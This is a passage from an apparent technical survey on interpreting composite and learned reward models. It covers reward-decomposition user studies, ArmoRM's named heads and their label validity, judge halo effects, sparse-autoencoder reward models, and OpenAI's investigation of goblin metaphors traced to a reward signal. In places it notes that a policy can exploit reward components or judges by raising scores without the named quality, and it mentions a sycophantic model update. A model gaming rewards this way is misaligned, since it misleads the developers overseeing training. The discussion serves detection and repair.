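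One group of participants saw these predictions as a bar chart, with one bar for each part of the reward. A second group saw saliency maps, which highlight the features of the game that most affect the predictions. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants guessed the agent's next move before seeing what it did and why. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

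Only the group with both bars and maps described the agent significantly better than the group with neither. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen bars did better than those who hadn't (p = 0.012), while the effect of maps was weaker (p = 0.086). Bars also helped people notice a fault. The agent predicted penalties for attacking its friends even in situations where it would never attack them, because it had sometimes acted at random while learning to make predictions. All eight people who pointed this out had seen the bars.

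Accuracy in predicting the agent's moves varied greatly between decisions, and no group improved over time. At three decisions, people given both kinds of explanation did worst and people given neither did best. Some participants said the amount of information was confusing, and the group given both kinds ran out of time most often.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers which parts of its reward an agent prioritises most, a question better suited to bars. After exclusions, 127 people judged agents driving on a motorway and 159 judged agents playing Pacman. Participants saw a few scenes from each agent's behaviour, with or without bars. The scenes were either a random sample or a policy summary, which selects moments when the choice of action matters most.

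Bars improved people's answers in both experiments. Summaries helped only in Pacman, and adding them to bars made no significant difference overall. They may help when an agent's priorities are close. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and these are the shares of correct answers about its priorities:

| | Random scenes | Policy summary |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 18% | 26% |
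| Bars | 44% | 55% |

Bars made people more accurate but had little effect on their confidence or satisfaction. People's own sense of how well they understand a reward is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

The Pacman test rather favoured the bars, though, because Septon and colleagues had worked out each agent's true priorities partly from its predicted rewards, which the bars display. They acknowledge that bars may have suited the task too well.

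They needed these predictions because the reward was misleading. Pacman earned 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and 20 to 160 for a ghost. The trained agent preferred normal pills because the maze contains so many of them, even though the point values would lead a reader to expect it to chase ghosts. The reward is easy to understand and its names are accurate, but anyone who ignores how often each opportunity comes up will predict the wrong behavior.

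### Transparent models and apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 crowdworkers, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features, and participants saw the weights or didn't. For ordinary apartments, the researchers chose examples where the two-feature and eight-feature models predicted the same price to the nearest $100,000, so that only the presentation differed.

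In the two experiments that tested how well people could work out a model's predictions, those who could see the two-feature model did best. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs, even though following them more closely would have improved their accuracy.

Both versions added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. More surprisingly, in the first two experiments, people who saw the weights corrected this error less than people who didn't. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants made their own estimate before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, except when a message pointed out the unusual layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. This fits their finding that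 the visible eight-feature model led to the worst results on typical apartments in the first two experiments.

That model also had a confusing weight. It subtracted money for each additional room, to compensate for the overlap between the total number of rooms and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers suggest that participants may have thought this was an error.

Transparency did help the researchers. They could see that the weight on bathrooms was too high for unusual apartments, and they used this to design the examples that the model would get wrong. Visible weights may help people who are looking for a model's faults, even if they don't help people using it for another task.

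### From games and prices to language models

Developers who inspect a composite reward are more like those researchers than like crowdworkers, since they have training, time and a reason to look for faults. The discouraging results on mistakes are therefore less relevant to them. But expertise doesn't ensure good predictions, since even experienced people often designed faulty rewards for the small grid world that Booth and colleagues studied.

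The encouraging results about bars apply less directly to language models trained with GRPO. The bars showed the game agent's predictions for each possible action, and the agent chose its actions by adding up those predictions. A language model trained with GRPO makes no such predictions. Developers can plot the component scores of answers it has written, but these show only how the reward rated the answers, not why the model wrote them. They can't expose a fault like the game agent's tendency to overestimate penalties.

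The findings about overload probably carry over, since six bars with maps, or eight weights, were already too much for many participants. For a long rubric, it seems sensible to show only the items where two answers differ, and to flag unusual answers separately.

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) reports a small test that is closer to language-model rewards. Fifteen crowdworkers read an objective's description, a rubric and some examples, then scored a language model's answers. Over 400 judgments, their scores correlated at 0.497 with those of a model that had done much the same task. The workers and the model therefore understood the descriptions in partly the same way, but each set of scores accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. The descriptions may have been vague, the model may have misapplied them, or the workers may have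 been careless. Comparing different workers' scores for the same answers would help to separate these explanations, because careful people should give similar scores when the descriptions are clear.

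## Whether a component's label matches what it measures

Label validity is the degree to which a reward component measures what its name says. A component called "safety" is named for what its designers wanted it to measure, or for what they called the ratings they trained it on. Developers who see the name will usually assume that the component measures safety. If it doesn't, they will misunderstand what the reward encourages, and a policy can raise its "safety" score by changing something else.

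ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 named scores, is the standard example of a learned reward with labels. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced it so that people could see why an answer scored well. The paper gives the example of a high score that is 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length. Someone who saw this breakdown could notice the bias towards long answers and remove it, but only if the component called "helpfulness" measures helpfulness.

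### How ArmoRM scores an answer

ArmoRM has 8 billion parameters and computes a score in four steps:

1. A shared network reads the prompt and the answer and turns them into a long list of numbers, called features.
2. Each of 19 heads computes its own weighted sum of these features, which predicts one rating, such as correctness, honesty or verbosity.
3. A correction subtracts some of the verbosity score from the other scores.
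4. A gating network, which sees only the prompt, produces 19 weights. None is negative, and they add up to 1. The total is the weighted sum of the corrected scores.

As a formula,

$$R(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y)-\lambda_i\,v(x,y)\big)$$

where $r_i$ is the score from head $i$, $v$ is the verbosity score, $\lambda_i$ sets the size of the correction and $g_i$ is the weight from the gating network.

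Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the heads on ratings instead of comparisons. Developers often convert ratings into comparisons, which record a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 the same way as a pair rated 2 and 3. The researchers instead rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and fitted the heads to them by ordinary linear regression. The ratings came from eight datasets, each covering only a few of the 19 heads, and the fitting ignored missing ratings. They trained the gating network last, on comparisons, and kept everything else fixed.

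Two of the heads are called "helpfulness". One predicts the ratings of about 200 human annotators in the United States, and the other predicts GPT-4's. The researchers sensibly kept them separate because the raters had followed different instructions. This shows that a head's name refers to a particular group of raters and their instructions. Four other heads, including "overall quality" and "prometheus-score", don't name a specific attribute.

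The verbosity correction was necessary because most of the scores rose with verbosity, and a sum with no negative weights would have risen too. The researchers chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity on one dataset, UltraFeedback. The correlation may return on other answers, such as those from a policy in training. The correction also depends on the verbosity head, so if that head measures verbosity badly, the error affects all the corrected scores.

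### Weights that change with the prompt

Wang, Xiong and colleagues wanted safety to count for a lot when a prompt could easily lead to an unsafe answer, and for little when it asks for help with a maths problem. A simplified version with two heads shows how this works. Suppose two answers from the health assistant have these scores, with $\lambda$ set to 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.25 for safety:

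| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Verbosity | Corrected helpfulness | Corrected safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

If the prompt asks how ibuprofen works, the gating network might give helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and safety 0.1. P's total is then 0.575 and Q's is 0.44. If the prompt asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a blood thinner, the weights might be 0.3 and 0.7, which gives P 0.425 and Q 0.68. The ranking reverses even though the head scores are the same. (In practice the heads read the prompt too, so their scores would probably also change.) The penalty for verbosity changes from 0.475 per point to 0.325, and nobody chose either figure.

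ArmoRM applies the same weights to every answer in a GRPO group, because the answers all respond to the same prompt. The weights vary between prompts, so *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, doesn't summarise the gating network as one fixed direction.

The model's documentation, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*, gives an example in which the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful". After the verbosity correction, the three largest weights in absolute value are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity, and 0.079 for instruction following.

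The code complexity head learned only from ratings of programming answers, so its training didn't determine what it should output for a list of adjectives, which contains no code. It still outputs a number, and the gating network learned to use whatever numbers helped it predict people's choices, regardless of their labels. This is only one prompt, and a large weight has little influence if the head gives similar scores to all the answers. Still, anyone who took the labels literally would conclude that the quality of a list of synonyms depends most on code complexity.

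### A tested total and untested heads

In June 2024, ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench. The ordinary reward model that supplied its shared network scored 83.6, GPT-4 Turbo as a judge scored 84.2, and a 340-billion-parameter reward model scored 89.3. Most of ArmoRM's improvement over the ordinary reward model came from reasoning and difficult chat prompts, and it did slightly worse on easier chat prompts.

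These results are good evidence that the total predicts which answer people prefer, but not that the labels match what the heads measure. If someone swapped the names "honesty" and "code style", every RewardBench result would stay the same. Wang, Xiong and colleagues don't report how accurate the individual heads are.

The documentation does compare five heads with human ratings for the synonym answer, on a scale from 0 to 4:

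| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Head's prediction | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

All five predictions are too low, though they are in roughly the right order. One answer isn't enough to show whether each head follows its own attribute. An unreviewed forum post reports that ArmoRM's heads are strongly correlated and that their accuracy varies greatly between test sets. The forum rejected the post under its rule against LLM-assisted writing.

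Researchers nevertheless use the heads to evaluate models. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trained a small Llama model on preferences based on pairs of ArmoRM heads, such as honesty and safety, then scored its answers with five heads. Three of the five had not been used in training, to simulate preferences new to the model. If the heads overlap a lot, improvement on these three is weak evidence that the model can satisfy new preferences. And a higher score from the honesty head shows that answers became more honest only if that head really measures honesty.

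### What a valid label requires

For a component's label to be valid, its scores must agree with human ratings of the named attribute and correlate with other attributes no more than the named attribute itself does. Psychologists call the first requirement convergent validity and the second discriminant validity.

According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), researchers studying language models as judges have mostly tested convergent validity and face validity (whether the output looks plausible). They have paid little attention to construct validity, which is whether the judge measures the concept it is supposed to measure. Face validity is particularly weak evidence here, because language models can sound coherent when they are wrong.

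A judge can also agree with labels for reasons unrelated to the quality they are meant to record. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), scoring methods that ignored that quality still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. A judge that agrees with 70% of such labels may therefore be much worse at measuring the quality than the figure suggests.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found an extreme case in the published code for LoRe, a 2025 method that learns different people's preferences from their choices. The code stored each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a programming list, which added brackets and quotation marks to the rejected answers. As a result, a component called "user preference" had mostly learned to detect punctuation. The model got about 98%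 of held-out comparisons right, but about 59% after Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting. Holding out data hadn't exposed the fault because the held-out answers contained the same brackets.

Testing the second requirement takes some care, because attributes really do go together. Suppose doctors rate the health assistant's answers for accuracy and for warmth, and the two ratings have a correlation of 0.6. A component called "medical accuracy" has a correlation of 0.7 with the accuracy ratings. If it responds only to what those ratings measure, plus random noise, its correlation with warmth should be about $0.7\times 0.6=0.42$. If the actual correlation is 0.65, the component probably responds to warmth as well. The partial correlation measures the excess:

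$$\frac{r_{cw}-r_{ca}\,r_{aw}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ca}^2)(1-r_{aw}^2)}}=\frac{0.65-0.42}{\sqrt{0.51\times 0.64}}\approx 0.40$$

Here $c$ is the component, $a$ is accuracy and $w$ is warmth. Errors in the doctors' own accuracy ratings can also cause some excess, so an excess is a reason to suspect the label but doesn't prove it wrong.

Edited answers give a more direct test. If someone changes a dose from 300 mg to 3,000 mg and leaves the rest of the answer alone, the accuracy score should fall and the warmth score should stay the same. If someone adds sympathy without changing any medical claim, the warmth score should rise and the accuracy score should stay the same. Both kinds of edit are necessary because a component that gives every answer the same score would pass every test where its score should stay the same.

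*A Judge Should Know What Changed* points out that training amounts to a long series of such edits by the policy, which may exploit any difference its judge can't detect.

A label can also be accurate for some answers but not others. The score from ArmoRM's code complexity head might be accurate for a program but meaningless for a list of synonyms. Tests therefore need to cover the kinds of prompts and answers that will come up in training.

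### Unnamed information in a named score

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts, then computes its output from those predictions alone, so that people can inspect the predictions and correct any that are wrong. ArmoRM has a similar structure, although its gating network also uses the prompt. The main threat to such designs is leakage, where a concept's score carries information about something else and the rest of the system uses it.

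Leakage is possible even when a component classifies every answer correctly. Suppose a learned scorer called "names the warning signs" gives these scores:

| | Warm answer | Cold answer |
|---|---|---|
| Names the warning signs | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Doesn't name them | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the scorer is right every time, so a developer who tests its accuracy will find no fault. But the reward uses the raw score, which warmth raises by 0.2.

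This matters more as training progresses. Once all the answers in a group name the warning signs, only warmth still changes this score. If half the answers are warm and no other component varies, GRPO gives the warm answers an advantage of +1 and the cold ones −1, the same as if their scores had been 1 and 0. The component then trains the policy only to be warm, even though it mostly measures warning signs.

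Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would fix this example, but the reward would no longer reflect how certain the scorer is. Rounding also wouldn't help if the scorer made real mistakes more often on warm answers than on cold ones. OpenAI's rule-based rewards use a grader's probability of "yes" as a feature, so they could have the same problem.

Training the concepts and the final output together is one source of leakage, because the scores can then change in ways that improve the output but no longer fit their names. ArmoRM avoids this because its heads were fixed before the gating network was trained. But its shared network had already been trained to predict overall preference before the heads were added. The heads base their predictions on that network's features, which probably emphasise whatever made people prefer an answer. If those features contain little information about honesty, for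 example, the honesty head will instead use whatever usually accompanies honest answers.

Some designs rely on this kind of overlap. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* uses attribute heads to help make an overall score more robust, and its theory assumes that the attribute scores, taken together, rise with overall preference. When a design benefits from shared information, there is little reason to expect each attribute score to measure only its own attribute.

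### Whether a judge's criteria move together

Judges with written criteria can have a similar problem. Human raters show a halo effect, in which a good general impression of a person raises that person's scores on unrelated traits. To avoid such effects, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows earlier recommendations and has the judge assess one criterion at a time in its main experiments.

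Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, examined how popular judges score answers on Arena-Hard Auto. For most criteria, the factor correlations (correlations between the underlying qualities that the scores seem to measure) were above 0.93. If five criteria have the same spread and every pair correlates at 0.93, a single common score accounts for 94% of their combined variation. Changing the weights on such criteria would hardly affect which answers win, and their separate names would add almost no information.

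Feuer and colleagues also checked how well each judge's overall verdict followed from its own scores on the criteria. For one judge, DeepSeek-R1-32B, the scores explained less than 10% of the variation in its verdicts. This problem can arise when a judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating, but not when a formula computes the total from the criteria scores. In the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, the single-rating method produced better policies.

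A well-argued essay is often well organised too, so high correlations between trait scores don't prove a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring with hypotheses registered in advance, separates the halo effect from real overlap between traits. The LLM judges' raw scores on different traits correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, similar to human raters' scores. The study attributes most of this correlation to real differences in writing ability. It then used a statistical model to remove the expected part of each score and correlated what was left.

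This residual halo averaged 0.26 across 12 judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The human baseline was 0.15, though the trained raters behind it ranged from almost no halo to 0.26. But the judges and the human raters had used different scoring schemes. When the judges scored the same traits as the human raters, they showed less halo than the humans did. So the study doesn't clearly show that halo is worse in language models than in people. Human ratings can have a halo too, which is a reason to be careful about using them as the standard for label validity.

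Grading criteria separately seems to help keep their scores distinct. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that judges tend to give similar scores on all dimensions even when an answer is clearly weaker on some. The effect was strongest where the judge scored several dimensions of creative writing, and weaker in role-playing tasks that assessed each dimension independently. The tasks differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate grading.

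Separate calls also can't remove all the overlap, because the judge reads the same answer each time, and fluent writing may raise every score.

Chen and colleagues argue that longer rubrics create more pairs of criteria that could interfere with each other. A rubric with 7 criteria has 21 such pairs, and one with 20 has 190. They also point out that some criteria legitimately depend on others. For example, an answer can't correctly explain why a stiff neck is urgent without mentioning a stiff neck. If the judge credits the explanation in an answer that never mentions one, a reward that simply adds up the scores includes that mistaken credit. So when two criteria are correlated, a developer has to ask whether the correlation comes from the judge or from the subject.

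A wrong label is one more reason to interpret fitted weights carefully. If a component called "warmth" mostly tracks accuracy, it may get a large weight because people value accuracy.

### Naming parts after finding them

ArmoRM's designers started with names and trained a head for each, while other methods find the components first and look for names afterwards. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) start with about 550,000 comparisons that don't record why anyone preferred an answer. For each comparison, they subtract the rejected answer's features from the preferred answer's. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Each direction becomes a head that can score answers.

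To justify this, Luo and colleagues offer an approximate derivation, which they say links the directions to ordinary preference learning. It doesn't work as written. They shift the differences so that their average is zero, and approximate $1-\sigma(u)$ by $\tfrac12+cu$ without giving the value of $c$, which is $-\tfrac14$. Their condition for the best direction $w$ is

$$\Sigma w=\frac{2\lambda}{c}\,w$$

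where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the differences and $\lambda$ is a positive penalty. With a negative $c$, this requires a negative eigenvalue, which a covariance matrix can't have, so the only solution is $w=0$. The average difference between preferred and rejected answers is what a reward model mainly learns from, and the shift removes it. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

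In those experiments, Luo and colleagues tested the first 100 heads on several attributes and reported the best head for each. These are the results for a model with 2 billion parameters, next to those of a single head trained on the same comparisons:

| Attribute | Single trained head | Best of 100 heads | Which head |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 9 and 26 (tied) |
| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% | 12 |
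| Linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 88.5% | 12 |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% | 34 |
| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% | 9 |

Choosing the best of 100 heads makes the results look better than they are. With about 80 test pairs per attribute, the best of 100 heads would reach about 64% accuracy by chance. Head 9's accuracy of 96% is far above that, so it does respond to something related to humour, but it would probably do somewhat worse on new pairs.

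The names are a bigger problem because head 9 is the best head for both humour and user-friendliness, so this test gives no reason to choose one name over the other. The test covers only the first requirement of a valid label. The names also don't carry over to other models. In a larger model, heads 7 and 37 were the best for humour.

The heads are uncorrelated across the comparisons used to find them. This doesn't establish good discriminant validity, because the attributes people have names for are often correlated. If two attributes have a correlation of 0.9, two uncorrelated heads can't both correlate above 0.85 with their own attribute.

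Reward Basis Decomposition, the method of Eldagla and colleagues, looks for what people's preferences have in common and how they differ. It gives person $u$ the reward

$$r_u(x,y)=e(x,y)^{\top}V(\bar w+\delta_u)$$

where $e(x,y)$ contains the answer's features, the columns of $V$ are shared reward directions, $\bar w$ contains the weights that everyone shares, and $\delta_u$ contains one person's deviations from them.

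The data don't determine the columns of $V$, so names for the columns are unreliable. Suppose one column measures accuracy, $a$, and the other warmth, $b$, and someone's reward is $2a+b$. Columns for $a+b$ and $a-b$ give the same reward with weights of 1.5 and 0.5. Everyone's weights can be converted this way without changing any prediction. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only the combined directions, $V\bar w$ for the population and $V(\bar w+\delta_u)$ for each person, which are the same for any choice of columns.

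They applied the method to two datasets that record who made each choice, Community Alignment and PRISM (unrelated to the policy-mixing method of the same name). On Community Alignment, the shared direction correctly predicted about 67% of held-out choices, 3 points more than the reward model they started from. Adding the personal deviations $\delta_u$ changed the accuracy by less than 0.1 points. It would be a mistake to call $\delta_u$ "this person's values", because it didn't help to predict the person's choices.

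The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. For artificial users with planted preferences, a user's own direction was 40 points more accurate than another user's. Real people may differ in ways that are too subtle for this method or that the model's features don't represent.

To find names for the shared direction, Eldagla and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs of answers that differed in one concept, such as confidence or formatting. They averaged the differences between the paired answers' features to get a direction for each concept. The shared direction matched 7 of 11 concepts better than random directions would, but all the matches were weak, with cosines below 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

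The concepts' own directions depended on which language model had written the examples. When two models wrote examples for six concepts from identical prompts, the directions for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.67. For repetition, the cosine was −0.25, so the two directions pointed partly opposite ways, although both sets of examples looked correct. The same reward could therefore appear to discourage repetition or encourage it, depending on whose examples were used. Some of the 11 names also referred to almost the same thing. For example, the directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98.

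Eldagla and colleagues also fitted the shared direction separately to two halves of the users. The two directions had a cosine of only 0.37, but their scores for held-out answers correlated at 0.92. Two components can therefore behave almost identically and still look quite different inside the network, so a developer checking a label should look first at how the component scores answers.

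## Tracing faults in a composite reward and in a single reward model

A component can help developers find a fault even if its name is misleading. When a trained model picks up a bad habit, they can score answers with and without the habit and see which component prefers it. Suppose the health assistant starts describing white blood cells as plucky little soldiers. Its reward now includes a judge for friendly tone, and these are the average scores for answers to the same questions:

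| Component | Weight | With soldiers | Without soldiers | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.005 |
| Citation | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Friendly tone | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.075 |

The answers with soldiers earn 0.08 more, and the tone judge accounts for 94% of that. This breakdown is exact in a weighted sum. With a single reward model, the developers would see only the 0.08 difference, so they would know that the reward favours answers with soldiers but not which of their aims is responsible.

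### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company made this kind of comparison to find out why its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

The first clear sign of the problem came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

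The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis looked at where the words appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality.

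The instructions explained part of this, but not why mentions seemed to increase from one release to the next. OpenAI suspected that training was the cause, so it used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. It compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it favoured the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

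OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the preference. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets (16 out of 21), and a reward with no overall preference for creatures would favour them in 16 or more of 21 only about 1% of the time. The result is therefore unlikely to be chance, though picking the most suspicious of several signals makes chance somewhat more likely.

That left the mentions from users who hadn't chosen the personality to explain. OpenAI tracked the words during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. The reward applied only when the instructions were present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Developers also reuse answers from reinforcement learning as examples for models to imitate, so a habit that one reward encourages can enter training data unrelated to it. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins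 in the imitation data for GPT-5.5, and after investigating further it identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, about four months after the first count. It also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out data with creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex against mentioning them.

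### What the separate signals contributed

OpenAI suspected that something in training was at fault, and having separate signals let it identify the one responsible and remove it. Much of the rest of the investigation would also have worked with a single reward model. For example, the link to the Nerdy personality came from ChatGPT's usage data. A developer could also have compared a single model's scores for answers with and without goblins, and would probably have found the strongest preference for goblins when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions, which would have pointed to the same part of training. But removing that preference would have meant changing the reward model's data and retraining it.

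Dividing the reward neither prevented the fault nor made it predictable. Someone who read the name "Nerdy personality", or even the full instructions, would have expected playful language but not goblins. Sycophancy had its own item in the rubric reward that Gaebler and colleagues fitted for Gemma, so the unwanted weight on it was visible before training, but nobody would have thought to write an item about goblins.

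The comparison also doesn't show exactly what the Nerdy reward responded to. Answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured playfulness in general. OpenAI could test this by removing only the creatures from some answers and scoring them again. The distinction makes little difference during training, which increases any behaviour that tends to accompany high rewards. It matters more when repairing the fault, because a penalty on the word "goblin" wouldn't reduce mentions of other creatures, such as pigeons.

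Component scores are less useful when a fault comes from several components acting together, because comparing them one by one could easily miss it. OpenAI's early assessment of the sycophantic GPT-4o update was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, caused the problem in combination.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Developers with a single reward model have no component scores to compare, but they can search for the answers it scores highest and lowest. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for single-token answers in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They used a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, then scored every token in the reward model's vocabulary as the answer. There were about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

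Tests of ten public reward models, including ArmoRM, found large differences in how they scored one-word answers to the same question. One model scored "LOVE" highest, while another from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. The first model's lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words about violence, and the second's mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also scored words for minority groups near the bottom, although the question was positive. In most of the ten models, common words tended to score higher than rare ones, which may be a bias inherited from the language models they were built from.

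Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with those of 12,515 website users, who had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of people, things and concepts. Among more than 7,000 items, "Black people" ranked about 203rd with the users but 6,591st on average with the reward models. The users weren't a representative sample, but a gap this large is hard to explain that way. The researchers suspect that such words appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data, so the models learned to penalise the words themselves. They couldn't confirm this because developers document their training data poorly.

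Unlike checking a list of known problems, an exhaustive search can reveal faults that nobody suspected. It is much less informative about long answers, where the same word may be welcome or offensive depending on context. The goblins appeared in metaphors within longer answers, so a test of one-word answers would probably have missed them. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a program that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. Many of the high-scoring strings it found were ungrammatical, and a policy with a KL penalty would be unlikely to write them.

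### A reward model built from sparse features

These searches treat the reward model as a black box. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, instead designed a reward model, SARM, whose score people can trace to features inside the network. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any given text. The hope is that each feature will correspond to one recognisable idea. They built SARM in four steps:

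1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using the last token of each of 50 million passages of general text.
2. They removed the layers above the middle one and attached the part of the autoencoder that computes the features, with its parameters frozen.
3. They gave each feature a weight, then trained the weights and the remaining Llama layers on ordinary comparisons with the Bradley-Terry method.
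4. GPT-4o read texts that activated each feature and wrote a description of it.

The score is

$$r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\,z_i(x,y)$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The largest version has 65,536 features, and at most 192 of them are active for any answer. In form this is a weighted sum like a composite reward's, except that nobody specified the parts.

The design works well in some ways. A feature described as "harmful actions and advice" has a negative weight, and one for calculations and programming has a positive weight. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant, good answers to safety prompts scored higher and other scores barely changed. However, they didn't train a policy with the edited reward, so they didn't test whether its behaviour would change only on safety prompts.

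The extra structure also didn't reduce accuracy. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, SARM scored 73.6, compared with 66.5 for ArmoRM and 71.8 for an ordinary reward model from the developers of the comparisons SARM was trained on. Replacing the pretrained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered SARM's score to 68.4, so the pretrained features contribute to its accuracy.

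The descriptions are less convincing. GPT-4o called one feature "ethical considerations", but one of its three published examples is a stock offer to answer further questions. The examples for "derogatory and offensive" include a mild joke about tourists in a bar. If the "ethical" feature mostly detects polite closing sentences, its positive weight rewards boilerplate, and a developer who trusted the description wouldn't notice. The third step may also have made the features less distinct, because it changed the layers that supply the autoencoder's input.

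*SparseRM* (2025), a related design, has a similar problem with feature names. It analyzes the ten most prominent features for judging truthfulness and links only four of them directly to correctness. One of those four responds to "concluding or summarizing statements".

### Finding preferences in the training data

A reward model learns its preferences from comparisons, so developers can look for faults in the comparisons before they train anything. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, do this in three steps:

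1. They convert the two answers in each comparison into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder then learns 32 features of these differences, about four of which are active for each pair.
2. A language model describes each feature after reading five pairs in which it is strongly active. Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers discard descriptions that don't match the feature's values significantly better than chance.
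3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length is held constant.

The second step makes the names more trustworthy than SARM's because it tests each name on pairs that weren't used to come up with it. In one dataset, annotators had explained some of their choices. About 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the features active for the pair in question, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

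Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets and found contradictory preferences. On LMArena, a site where the public compares chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. Developers who mix the two datasets may therefore train a reward model on conflicting preferences without realising it.

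The researchers then used the refusal feature to find harmful examples in the LMArena data and corrected their labels. This improved safety on RewardBench 2 by 37% without reducing overall performance. So a fault in a single reward model can have a specific, repairable cause, much like a fault in one component of a composite reward.

However, the list of features is incomplete. On average, it achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices, and faults could lie in the third it missed. With only 32 features per dataset, a habit as rare as the early goblins would probably not have its own feature. Movva and colleagues also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, because the numerical representations they used are unlikely to capture correctness. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) similarly compresses preference data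 into a short list of written principles, which can also reveal annotators' biases.

### Predicting what a model will learn

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested whether features in the data predict how a policy will change. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, the training dataset for the OLMo 3 models. DPO fits the policy directly to comparisons, without a separate reward model, so the data have no named parts.

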